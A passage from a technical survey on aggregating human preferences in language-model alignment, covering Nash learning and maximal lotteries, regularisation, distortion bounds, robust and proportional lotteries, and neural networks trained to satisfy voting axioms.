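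A deployed model must also sample as it did in training. Many developers lower the sampling temperature to make responses more predictable, which would concentrate the lottery on its most likely response. In this case that response is B, even though a majority prefers A to B.

### The pull towards the starting model

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model changes the game. In Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, the regularised game has the pay-off

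$$\frac{V(p,q)}{n} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL is the standard measure of distance between two distributions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Each player pays for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At the equilibrium,

$$p(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{V(a,p)/(n\lambda)} .$$

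The pull damps the circling. With very small steps, the distance to this new equilibrium shrinks steadily, so the latest model converges and the developer can discard the earlier rounds. But the new equilibrium differs from the maximal lottery. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives all three responses equal probability, training on the eleven-voter cycle ends at about 22% for A, 55% for B and 22% for C. C's share is twice what it gets in the maximal lottery.

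A Condorcet winner can also stop being the most likely response. In the five-voter profile, the same pull leaves A with 83% of the probability. As $\lambda$ grows, A's lead over B shrinks, and when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.87, B becomes more likely than A. This happens because a strong pull keeps the opponent close to an even mix of responses, and the Borda winner does best against an even mix. The sigmoid loss also produces the Borda order when a strong penalty keeps rewards small.

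In practice the starting model is not an even mix. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a model trained only to predict text to a random dictatorship, a rule that picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. The voters in this comparison are the people who wrote the training text, and those who wrote more have more influence. A pull towards the starting model therefore gives some weight to these writers' opinions, even though no one asked them to vote.

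### Three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested self-play and standard RLHF by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They drew 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters and used no penalty for drift. In the first test, three voters ranked blue first, then red, then green, and two ranked red first, then green, then blue. This is the five-voter profile with blue as A, red as B and green as C.

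| Simulated voters | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, three colours | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same voters without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three voters in an even cycle | One arbitrary colour | About a third each |

The first two rows match the theory well. Removing green, which nobody ranked first, changed the RLHF model's answer but not the self-play model's. The third row is weaker evidence because the maximal lottery of an even cycle gives each colour equal probability, and the self-play training setup also pushed towards equal probabilities. It used a raised entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers, and forced 10% of each batch to be an even sample of the three colours. A cycle with unequal majorities would have shown whether the result came from the training setup or from learning the maximal lottery.

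The experiment also left out the error that a preference model would introduce, because self-play looked up the vote shares in the dataset, while the RLHF model relied on a trained reward model. The results therefore show how the two methods aggregate known votes, but do not test whether a preference model can predict votes on new responses.

### Smooth pay-offs that keep the guarantees

A developer might prefer a pay-off other than the vote share $w$, or might have a preference model that distorts $w$. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces $w$ with a function $\Psi(w)$ and works out which functions keep which guarantees, assuming that no two responses are exactly tied.

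The game always picks the Condorcet winner if and only if $\Psi(w) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for every $w$ below one half and $\Psi(w) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for every $w$ above it. This condition is mild, and $\Psi$ doesn't have to be increasing. A preference model can therefore get the size of every majority wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it correctly predicts which side wins each one and predicts an even split between a response and itself. For nearly tied pairs, finding out which side wins can still take thousands of votes.

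When there is no Condorcet winner, voting theorists look at the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates that each beat everyone outside the group. A rule is Smith consistent if it gives weight only to members of this set. For functions that are continuous at one half, Shi and colleagues prove that this requires one more condition:

$$\Psi(w) + \Psi(1-w) = 2\,\Psi(\tfrac12).$$

In other words, a win must add exactly as much as the matching loss subtracts. Both the vote share $w$ and its log-odds, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, satisfy this.

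An example based on their proof shows what can happen otherwise. Three equal groups rank A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. In each group, 49% of the voters place a fourth candidate, D, above the other three, and 51% place it below them. D loses to each of the others, so the Smith set is A, B and C. Suppose the pay-off is $\log w$, which satisfies the Condorcet condition but not the symmetry condition. D guarantees at least $\log 0.49 = -0.71$ against any opponent. Against an opponent who mixes A, B and C equally, each of those three averages −0.73. The game therefore gives D all the weight, because a heavy defeat lowers the logarithm more than a victory of the same size raises it, and D never loses heavily.

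Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee the symmetry. Such a model may predict that 60% prefer $a$ to $b$ when $a$ is listed first, but that 45% prefer $b$ to $a$ when $b$ is listed first. Developers can fix this by averaging the predictions for the two orders.

Smoothing the majority step preserves Smith consistency here. Shi and colleagues show that a pay-off of 1 for a majority and −1 for a minority is Smith consistent even though it is discontinuous, and the smooth curve $\tanh((2w-1)/\tau)$ satisfies their conditions at every temperature $\tau$. On the eleven-voter cycle, a high temperature gives the lottery 1/3, 5/9, 1/9, and a low one approaches a third for each candidate, because only the directions of the majorities then matter. The temperature changes how the lottery divides probability within the Smith set but never gives any to a candidate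 outside it. Soft Copeland, by contrast, could rank first a candidate that the Copeland rule does not pick. However, a curved pay-off is not linear in the vote shares, so the developer needs a fitted preference model or several votes per pair.

### How much average welfare can be lost

Following majorities can make people worse off on average if a small majority mildly prefers one response and a large minority strongly prefers another. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model achieves. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with the same sharpness $s$. At $s = 5$, someone who values two responses at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

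With unlimited data, the distortion of a maximal lottery is at most

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}} .$$

The proof needs only one inequality. A response's average vote share minus one half is at most $s/4$ times its average utility, minus a smaller multiple of its opponent's average utility. Because the maximal lottery does not lose to the response with the highest welfare, applying the inequality to that contest bounds how far that response's welfare can exceed the lottery's.

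No method can do better if each person gives only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority gives a tiny value to every response except that one. They balance the groups so that the votes on every pair split evenly. The minority's favourite has much higher average utility than the other responses, but the votes can't be used to identify it.

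| Sharpness $s$ | Bound for the maximal lottery, also the best possible | Proved upper bound for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The Borda rule's true worst case may be lower than its upper bound, but for large $s$ it is at least about $s$, twice the maximal lottery's worst case. Both guarantees weaken as people choose more consistently. When choices are noisy, people who care strongly about a pair vote more reliably than people who are almost indifferent, so the vote shares contain some information about how strong preferences are. That information is lost when people are perfectly consistent, because their votes then show only which response they prefer.

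The gap widens when the trained model must stay close to the starting model, because the distortion of RLHF and DPO can then grow exponentially with $s$, while Nash learning keeps the same bound. In the example that proves this, almost all comparisons involve a response $c$ that the starting model hardly ever produces. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore scores $a$ and $b$ mainly by how they do against $c$, and ranks them wrongly against each other. The limit on drift rules out $c$, so the trained model produces the worse of $a$ and $b$. Nash learning avoids this error because its opponent is under the same limit, so the comparison between $a$ and $b$ determines the outcome.

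These are worst-case results, and the exponential example depends on a large mismatch between the responses being compared and those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, a case closer to common practice.

### When the lottery depends on who votes

In Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment, Nash learning raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The worst group's distortion was 1.28, compared with 1.12 when everyone got an even mix of the four coffees. In a second experiment, in which a language model rated six answers to a question, Nash learning did better than an even mix (1.36 against 1.74), partly because two of the answers were factually wrong.

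Khalaf and colleagues study the same weakness in model evaluation, where the candidates are language models and the lottery replaces a leaderboard. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users' preferences form a cycle, in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. Within each group, every majority is 80 to 20. If 49% of the users speak English, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of about 49.5% each. At 51%, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, although Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to it by 80 to 20.

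They propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of plausible mixes of users:

$$\max_p \; \min_{\text{mixes}} \; \min_q \; V(p,q).$$

The developer chooses a radius $\rho$, the largest fraction of the population that may shift between groups. At $\rho = 0$ the method gives the ordinary maximal lottery, and at $\rho = 1$ it protects every group separately. The lottery is the solution to a linear program whose size grows with the number of candidates times the number of groups. In the two-language example with $\rho = 1$, the lottery picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3 (an original calculation). It wins at least 40% of comparisons in either group against any rival, while model 1 alone could win as few as 20%.

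The protection weakens the Condorcet guarantee. Model 1 gets a probability of only 2/3 even when it is the Condorcet winner of the combined population. Khalaf and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that a robust lottery always picks a candidate if it beats or ties with every rival in every plausible mix and beats each of them in at least one.

Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on LMArena, a website where people compare the responses of anonymous chatbots, and grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one also gave weight to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, a larger radius raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on fitted and held-out votes shrank from about 6% to about 2%, so the ordinary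 lottery had partly fitted noise. They did not train a language model in these tests. Using the same objective in Nash learning would require group labels for the voters and a preference model for each group.

### Proportional shares instead of a winner

Kim and colleagues object to the majority guarantee itself. When 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another, standard RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning give the first response all the probability. They want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Their axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires the probability to be at least some positive fraction of that share. Maximal lotteries and the Borda rule violate it, however small the fraction.

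A random dictatorship matches the shares exactly, but comparisons do not contain enough information to run it. If half the voters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, but the first choices are A and C in the first case and B and C in the second. In a related result, Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth pay-off in the Nash game can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target distribution, even if the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model.

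Kim and colleagues therefore use the comparisons to work out which first-choice shares are possible, and build a lottery that satisfies their axiom for all of them. For example, everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each rival, so A's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest vote share against any rival. In the five-voter profile, these upper limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, which happen to be the true shares. In the eleven-voter cycle, the limits for A, B and C are 3/11, 5/11 and 4/11, and B's limit is higher than its true share of 4/11.

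Kim and colleagues add a softmax relaxation that shifts weight smoothly from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner, so developers can choose between the two. A simple rule of this type, chosen here for illustration, gives each candidate a weight of $u\,e^{\kappa u}$, where $u$ is its lowest vote share. A Condorcet winner is the only candidate with $u$ above one half, so it gets almost all the weight when $\kappa$ is large.

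| $\kappa$ | A's probability with a 60–40 split | A's probability with a 51–49 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 51% |
| 10 | 92% | 56% |
| 20 | 99% | 61% |

The table uses the two rankings from the five-voter profile, and the majority's ranking is A, B, C. A's probability now changes gradually as its vote share passes one half, which no rule with the full Condorcet guarantee allows. An option that wins narrowly gets only a small advantage. Raising $\kappa$ increases that advantage but makes the model more sensitive to a few votes. Kim and colleagues report that their method works both on recommendation tasks with a fixed list of options and on language models.

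## Training a network to vote, with axioms as penalties

The methods so far start from a known voting rule and work around its jumps. A developer can instead use a neural network as the voting rule, which takes a profile and returns a probability for each candidate. Gradient descent adjusts the network to imitate a known rule, pick candidates that score well on a measure of welfare, or avoid penalties for breaking axioms. A penalty discourages violations but, unlike a constraint in a linear program, doesn't rule them out.

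### Equal treatment by design

The network's design can guarantee two axioms, anonymity and neutrality, before training starts. Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. Neutrality means that renaming the candidates renames the result in the same way and changes nothing else.

Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*, use several designs that guarantee anonymity. The simplest has the form

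$$F(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n h(v_i)\Big),$$

where $v_i$ is voter $i$'s ballot, and $h$ and $\rho$ are smaller networks. Swapping two voters only reorders the sum, so the result stays the same whatever the weights. The same network also accepts any number of voters. Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVoting*, get anonymity by giving the network only counts, such as how many voters prefer each candidate to each other one.

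*Objective Social Choice* (2020) uses layers that treat all candidates alike to make the network neutral. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, instead run an ordinary network on every renaming of the candidates, undo each renaming and average the outputs. This takes 120 runs for five candidates and about 40 million for eleven.

### Imitating a rule

To imitate a rule, the developer generates random elections, computes each winner with the rule, and trains the network to predict that winner. The rule's jumps affect only the labels, so they don't block gradient descent. The table shows how often two of Anil and Bao's networks picked the rule's winner in new elections. Unlike the plain network, the Set Transformer is anonymous by design.

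| Rule | Set Transformer | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | 100% | 100% |
| Borda | 99% | 95% |
| Kemeny | 94% | 76% |
| Copeland | 82% | 81% |
| Maximin (mildest worst defeat) | 80% | 75% |

The elections had up to 29 candidates, except those for the Kemeny rule, which had at most ten because of the computation needed to label them, so the Kemeny figures are not comparable with the others. On three sets of real preferences, about sushi, films and puzzles, every network reached at least 96% on every rule. These elections had at most ten candidates and probably fewer near ties.

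Matone and colleagues' results suggest why majority rules are harder to imitate. In their elections, 44 voters ranked 11 candidates. A network given the direction of each pairwise majority always found the Copeland winner, while one given the vote shares found it 8.7% of the time, no better than guessing. To get the directions from the shares, the second network would have had to learn the jump at one half by itself, although such a low figure may also just reflect a failed training run.

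Anil and Bao also trained networks to maximise welfare. They drew random utilities for the voters, labelled each election with the candidate that had the highest total utility, and showed the network only the rankings. With one common way of drawing utilities, the networks picked this candidate 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 56% for the Borda rule. The rule with the highest possible average welfare picked it 65% of the time, less often than the networks, because it maximises average welfare rather than the number of correct picks. Anil and Bao leave the worst-case behaviour of their networks to future work.

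### Accurate imitation without the axioms

Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested whether networks that imitate a voting rule also satisfy its axioms. They trained three types of network on plurality, Borda and Copeland winners, with up to 77 voters and 7 candidates. One network trained on plurality was wrong on only 4.6% of profiles but violated neutrality on 19.5%, although plurality never does.

The neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test, because a profile passes only if the network gives matching answers under 50 random renamings. If errors were independent and equally likely under every renaming, a network with a 4.6% error rate would get the original profile and all 50 renamings right only about 9% of the time. The errors must therefore be concentrated on certain profiles, presumably close elections.

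Adding renamed copies of the training elections did not reliably improve neutrality compared with adding the same number of new elections. But renamed copies could replace nine-tenths of the freshly sampled elections with hardly any loss of accuracy for two of the three network types.

### A penalty for missing the Condorcet winner

Hornischer and Terzopoulou then trained networks without any rule to imitate, using only penalties for breaking axioms. Their Condorcet penalty measures how far the network's output is from picking the Condorcet winner with certainty. If the output is a lottery $p$ and $c$ is the Condorcet winner, the penalty is

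$$L_C = -\log p(c),$$

and it is zero if the profile has no Condorcet winner. Whether $c$ is the Condorcet winner depends only on the votes, which stay fixed during training, so the penalty is smooth in the network's weights.

A is the Condorcet winner in the five-voter profile, where three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.6 and C 0.1. The penalty is $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$. If each probability $p(a)$ is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, the slopes of the penalty with respect to the scores of A, B and C are −0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. A gradient step of size 1 on these scores raises A's probability to 0.59, lowers B's to 0.32 and C's to 0.09, and reduces the penalty to 0.53.

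Other penalties discourage violations of Pareto optimality and independence. Pareto optimality rules out electing a candidate that every voter ranks below some other candidate. Independence requires that a losing candidate not become a winner as long as no voter changes the order of that candidate and a current winner. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks classify each candidate separately as a winner or loser, so they could avoid some penalties by electing nobody, which a further penalty discourages. The total penalty can't reach zero on all profiles, because Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out satisfying anonymity, Pareto optimality and independence together.

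The table shows how often several networks and rules satisfied each axiom in random elections with up to 55 voters and 5 candidates. All of them satisfied the Pareto axiom in every test.

| | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, with an anonymity penalty | 77.8% | 75.8% | 92.5% | 39.5% |
| Network anonymous by design | 100% | 72.5% | 94.2% | 41.8% |
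| The same network, averaged over renamings | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 41.2% |
| Borda | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 37.2% |
| Copeland | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.0% |
| Stable Voting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43.0% |

Hornischer and Terzopoulou conclude that networks learn to vote with principles when they optimise the axioms directly. On average, the best network satisfies the axioms more often than Borda or Copeland, and about as often as Stable Voting, a recent hand-designed rule. But its perfect scores on anonymity and neutrality come from its design and the averaging, not from the penalties. Even with the Condorcet penalty, it misses 3.2% of Condorcet winners, compared with 4.5% for Borda, which involves no training. With 400 test profiles per axiom, that difference is within sampling error.

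### Fine-tuning against the no-show paradox

Some axioms compare the results of different profiles. A rule suffers from the no-show paradox if a voter can get a better result by staying at home. Matone and colleagues first trained networks to imitate a rule's lottery, then fine-tuned them with a penalty for this paradox added to the imitation loss. Let $P$ be the network's lottery when everyone votes and $P_{-i}$ its lottery when voter $i$ abstains. A suitable penalty is

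$$\max_i \max_k \big[P_{-i}(\text{voter } i\text{'s top } k) - P(\text{voter } i\text{'s top } k)\big],$$

the largest amount of probability that any voter could move to their favourite candidates by abstaining. In the paper's formula, the two terms are the other way round, which would penalise votes that help the voter. If the code has the same error, the reported figures don't measure the paradox.

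For a network that received both counts and majority directions, fine-tuning reduced the average penalty on the Copeland rule from 0.222 to 0.0000 in 1,056 test elections. The network's lottery stayed within about 3 percentage points of Copeland's on average. Yet Matone and colleagues cite a theorem that no rule can both always pick the Condorcet winner and avoid the paradox when there are at least 4 candidates and 12 voters. The fine-tuned network must therefore fail one of these axioms on some profile, even though its measured penalty is zero.

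A network can also avoid the penalty by ignoring the votes, because abstaining then changes nothing. This probably happened when the network received only the pairwise counts. Fine-tuning reduced its penalty on the Borda rule from 0.296 to 0, but its average error per candidate rose from 0.009 to 0.162, close to the error of about 0.165 that a fixed lottery would have.

### How often rules break axioms

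*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) measures how often voting rules break axioms in elections that choose a committee of several candidates. The researchers check every axiom on every test profile, and the axiom violation rate is the fraction of checks that the chosen committees fail. Profiles to which an axiom doesn't apply count as satisfying it, which lowers the rate. Even the worst possible committees have an average rate of only 0.440. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) applies the same measure to procedures that choose between voting rules.

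Caiata and colleagues searched all committees for the one with the fewest axiom violations on each training profile, then trained a network to imitate that choice instead of turning the axioms into smooth penalties. The elections had 50 voters and 5 to 7 candidates. The table gives violation rates for 7 candidates, averaged over many ways of generating votes. The Condorcet axiom here requires the rule to elect a committee whose members all beat every outsider, whenever such a committee exists. Local stability requires that no group of voters large enough to deserve a seat prefers the same outsider to every committee member.

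| | All 13 axioms | Condorcet | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| Borda | 0.021 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.048 | 0.442 | 0.001 |
| Fewest total violations possible | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| Random committee | 0.237 | 0.845 | 0.419 |

The network's lead over Borda depends entirely on the Condorcet axiom. On the other twelve axioms, Borda does slightly better, averaging 0.013 to the network's 0.017 (lower is better). A developer who cares most about minorities might prefer the single transferable vote, which passes surplus votes to voters' next choices and almost never breaks local stability.

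Caiata and colleagues also minimised the violation rate directly, without a network or gradients. They started from the Borda points for each place on a ballot and used simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse results less often as it runs. The new points broke fewer axioms than Borda's for five of the six committee sizes and tied for the sixth. The result is a list of seven numbers, which is much easier to inspect than a network.

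### What a low violation rate guarantees

Unlike a theorem, which covers every profile, a measured violation rate describes only the profiles tested. If a network passes on all 400 random profiles, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.75% of profiles from the same source. But 55 voters can rank five candidates in about $10^{114}$ ways, so even a tiny failure rate means the network fails on an enormous number of profiles.

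The violation rate also depends on the electorate. When a fraction $x$ of the voters rank A, B, C and the rest rank B, C, A, the Borda rule misses the Condorcet winner if $x$ is between one half and two thirds, as in the five-voter profile. If every value of $x$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the violation rate is about 17%. It is zero if $x$ is always above 0.7, and 100% if $x$ is always between 0.5 and 0.6.

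If no profile becomes more than $K$ times as likely, the violation rate grows at most $K$-fold. This bound is weak when there are many voters, because $K$ can be large even if each voter's ranking probabilities change little. For example, if each of 50 independent voters becomes 10% more likely to submit a particular ranking, the profile in which all 50 submit it becomes about 117 times as likely.

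Tests on real votes show that the source of the profiles can matter a lot. Caiata and colleagues' networks had a violation rate of 0.102 on real elections from PrefLib, which is about a third of the rate for random committees (0.303) but about six times the rate in the table. Matone and colleagues trained on random rankings, and their Borda network's accuracy fell from 84% on such rankings to 40% on PrefLib. With 44 random voters, about 95% of vote shares lie between 0.35 and 0.65, so the training data probably included few of the lopsided contests that are common in real elections. Their Copeland network, which could get the majority directions directly from its input, still reached 98% on PrefLib.

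For axioms that compare profiles, the measured violation rate also depends on how thoroughly the test searches for violations. An and Du describe this problem in neural networks that run auctions. Training penalises the largest gain a bidder could get by lying, which an algorithm estimates by searching over false bids. A weak search underestimates this gain, so an auction can look safe in training even though a bidder who finds better false bids can profit from lying. Some auction networks avoid the problem with a design that makes honesty optimal whatever the weights, just as summing over ballots guarantees anonymity.

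### Few candidates and no language models

All these networks were trained on small elections.

| Study | Voters in training | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and Bao | up to 99 | up to 29 (10 for Kemeny) |
| Matone and colleagues | 44 | 11 |
| Hornischer and Terzopoulou | up to 77 | up to 7 (5 with axiom penalties) |
| Caiata and colleagues | 50 | 5 to 7 |

None of the four studies reports using its network to train a language model. A developer who wanted to do this would need many people's rankings of the same responses, which separate reward models could predict. The developer could then use the network's probability for each response as the reward in reinforcement learning.

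The number of candidates may not be the main obstacle, since InstructGPT's labellers ranked at most nine responses at a time. But with so few responses, a developer can compute the exact Copeland or Kemeny winner and reward it directly. A trained network has weaker guarantees than these rules, so it would be worth using only if it had an advantage they lack, such as higher average welfare or a gradient that developers could use to train the reward models that predict the votes.
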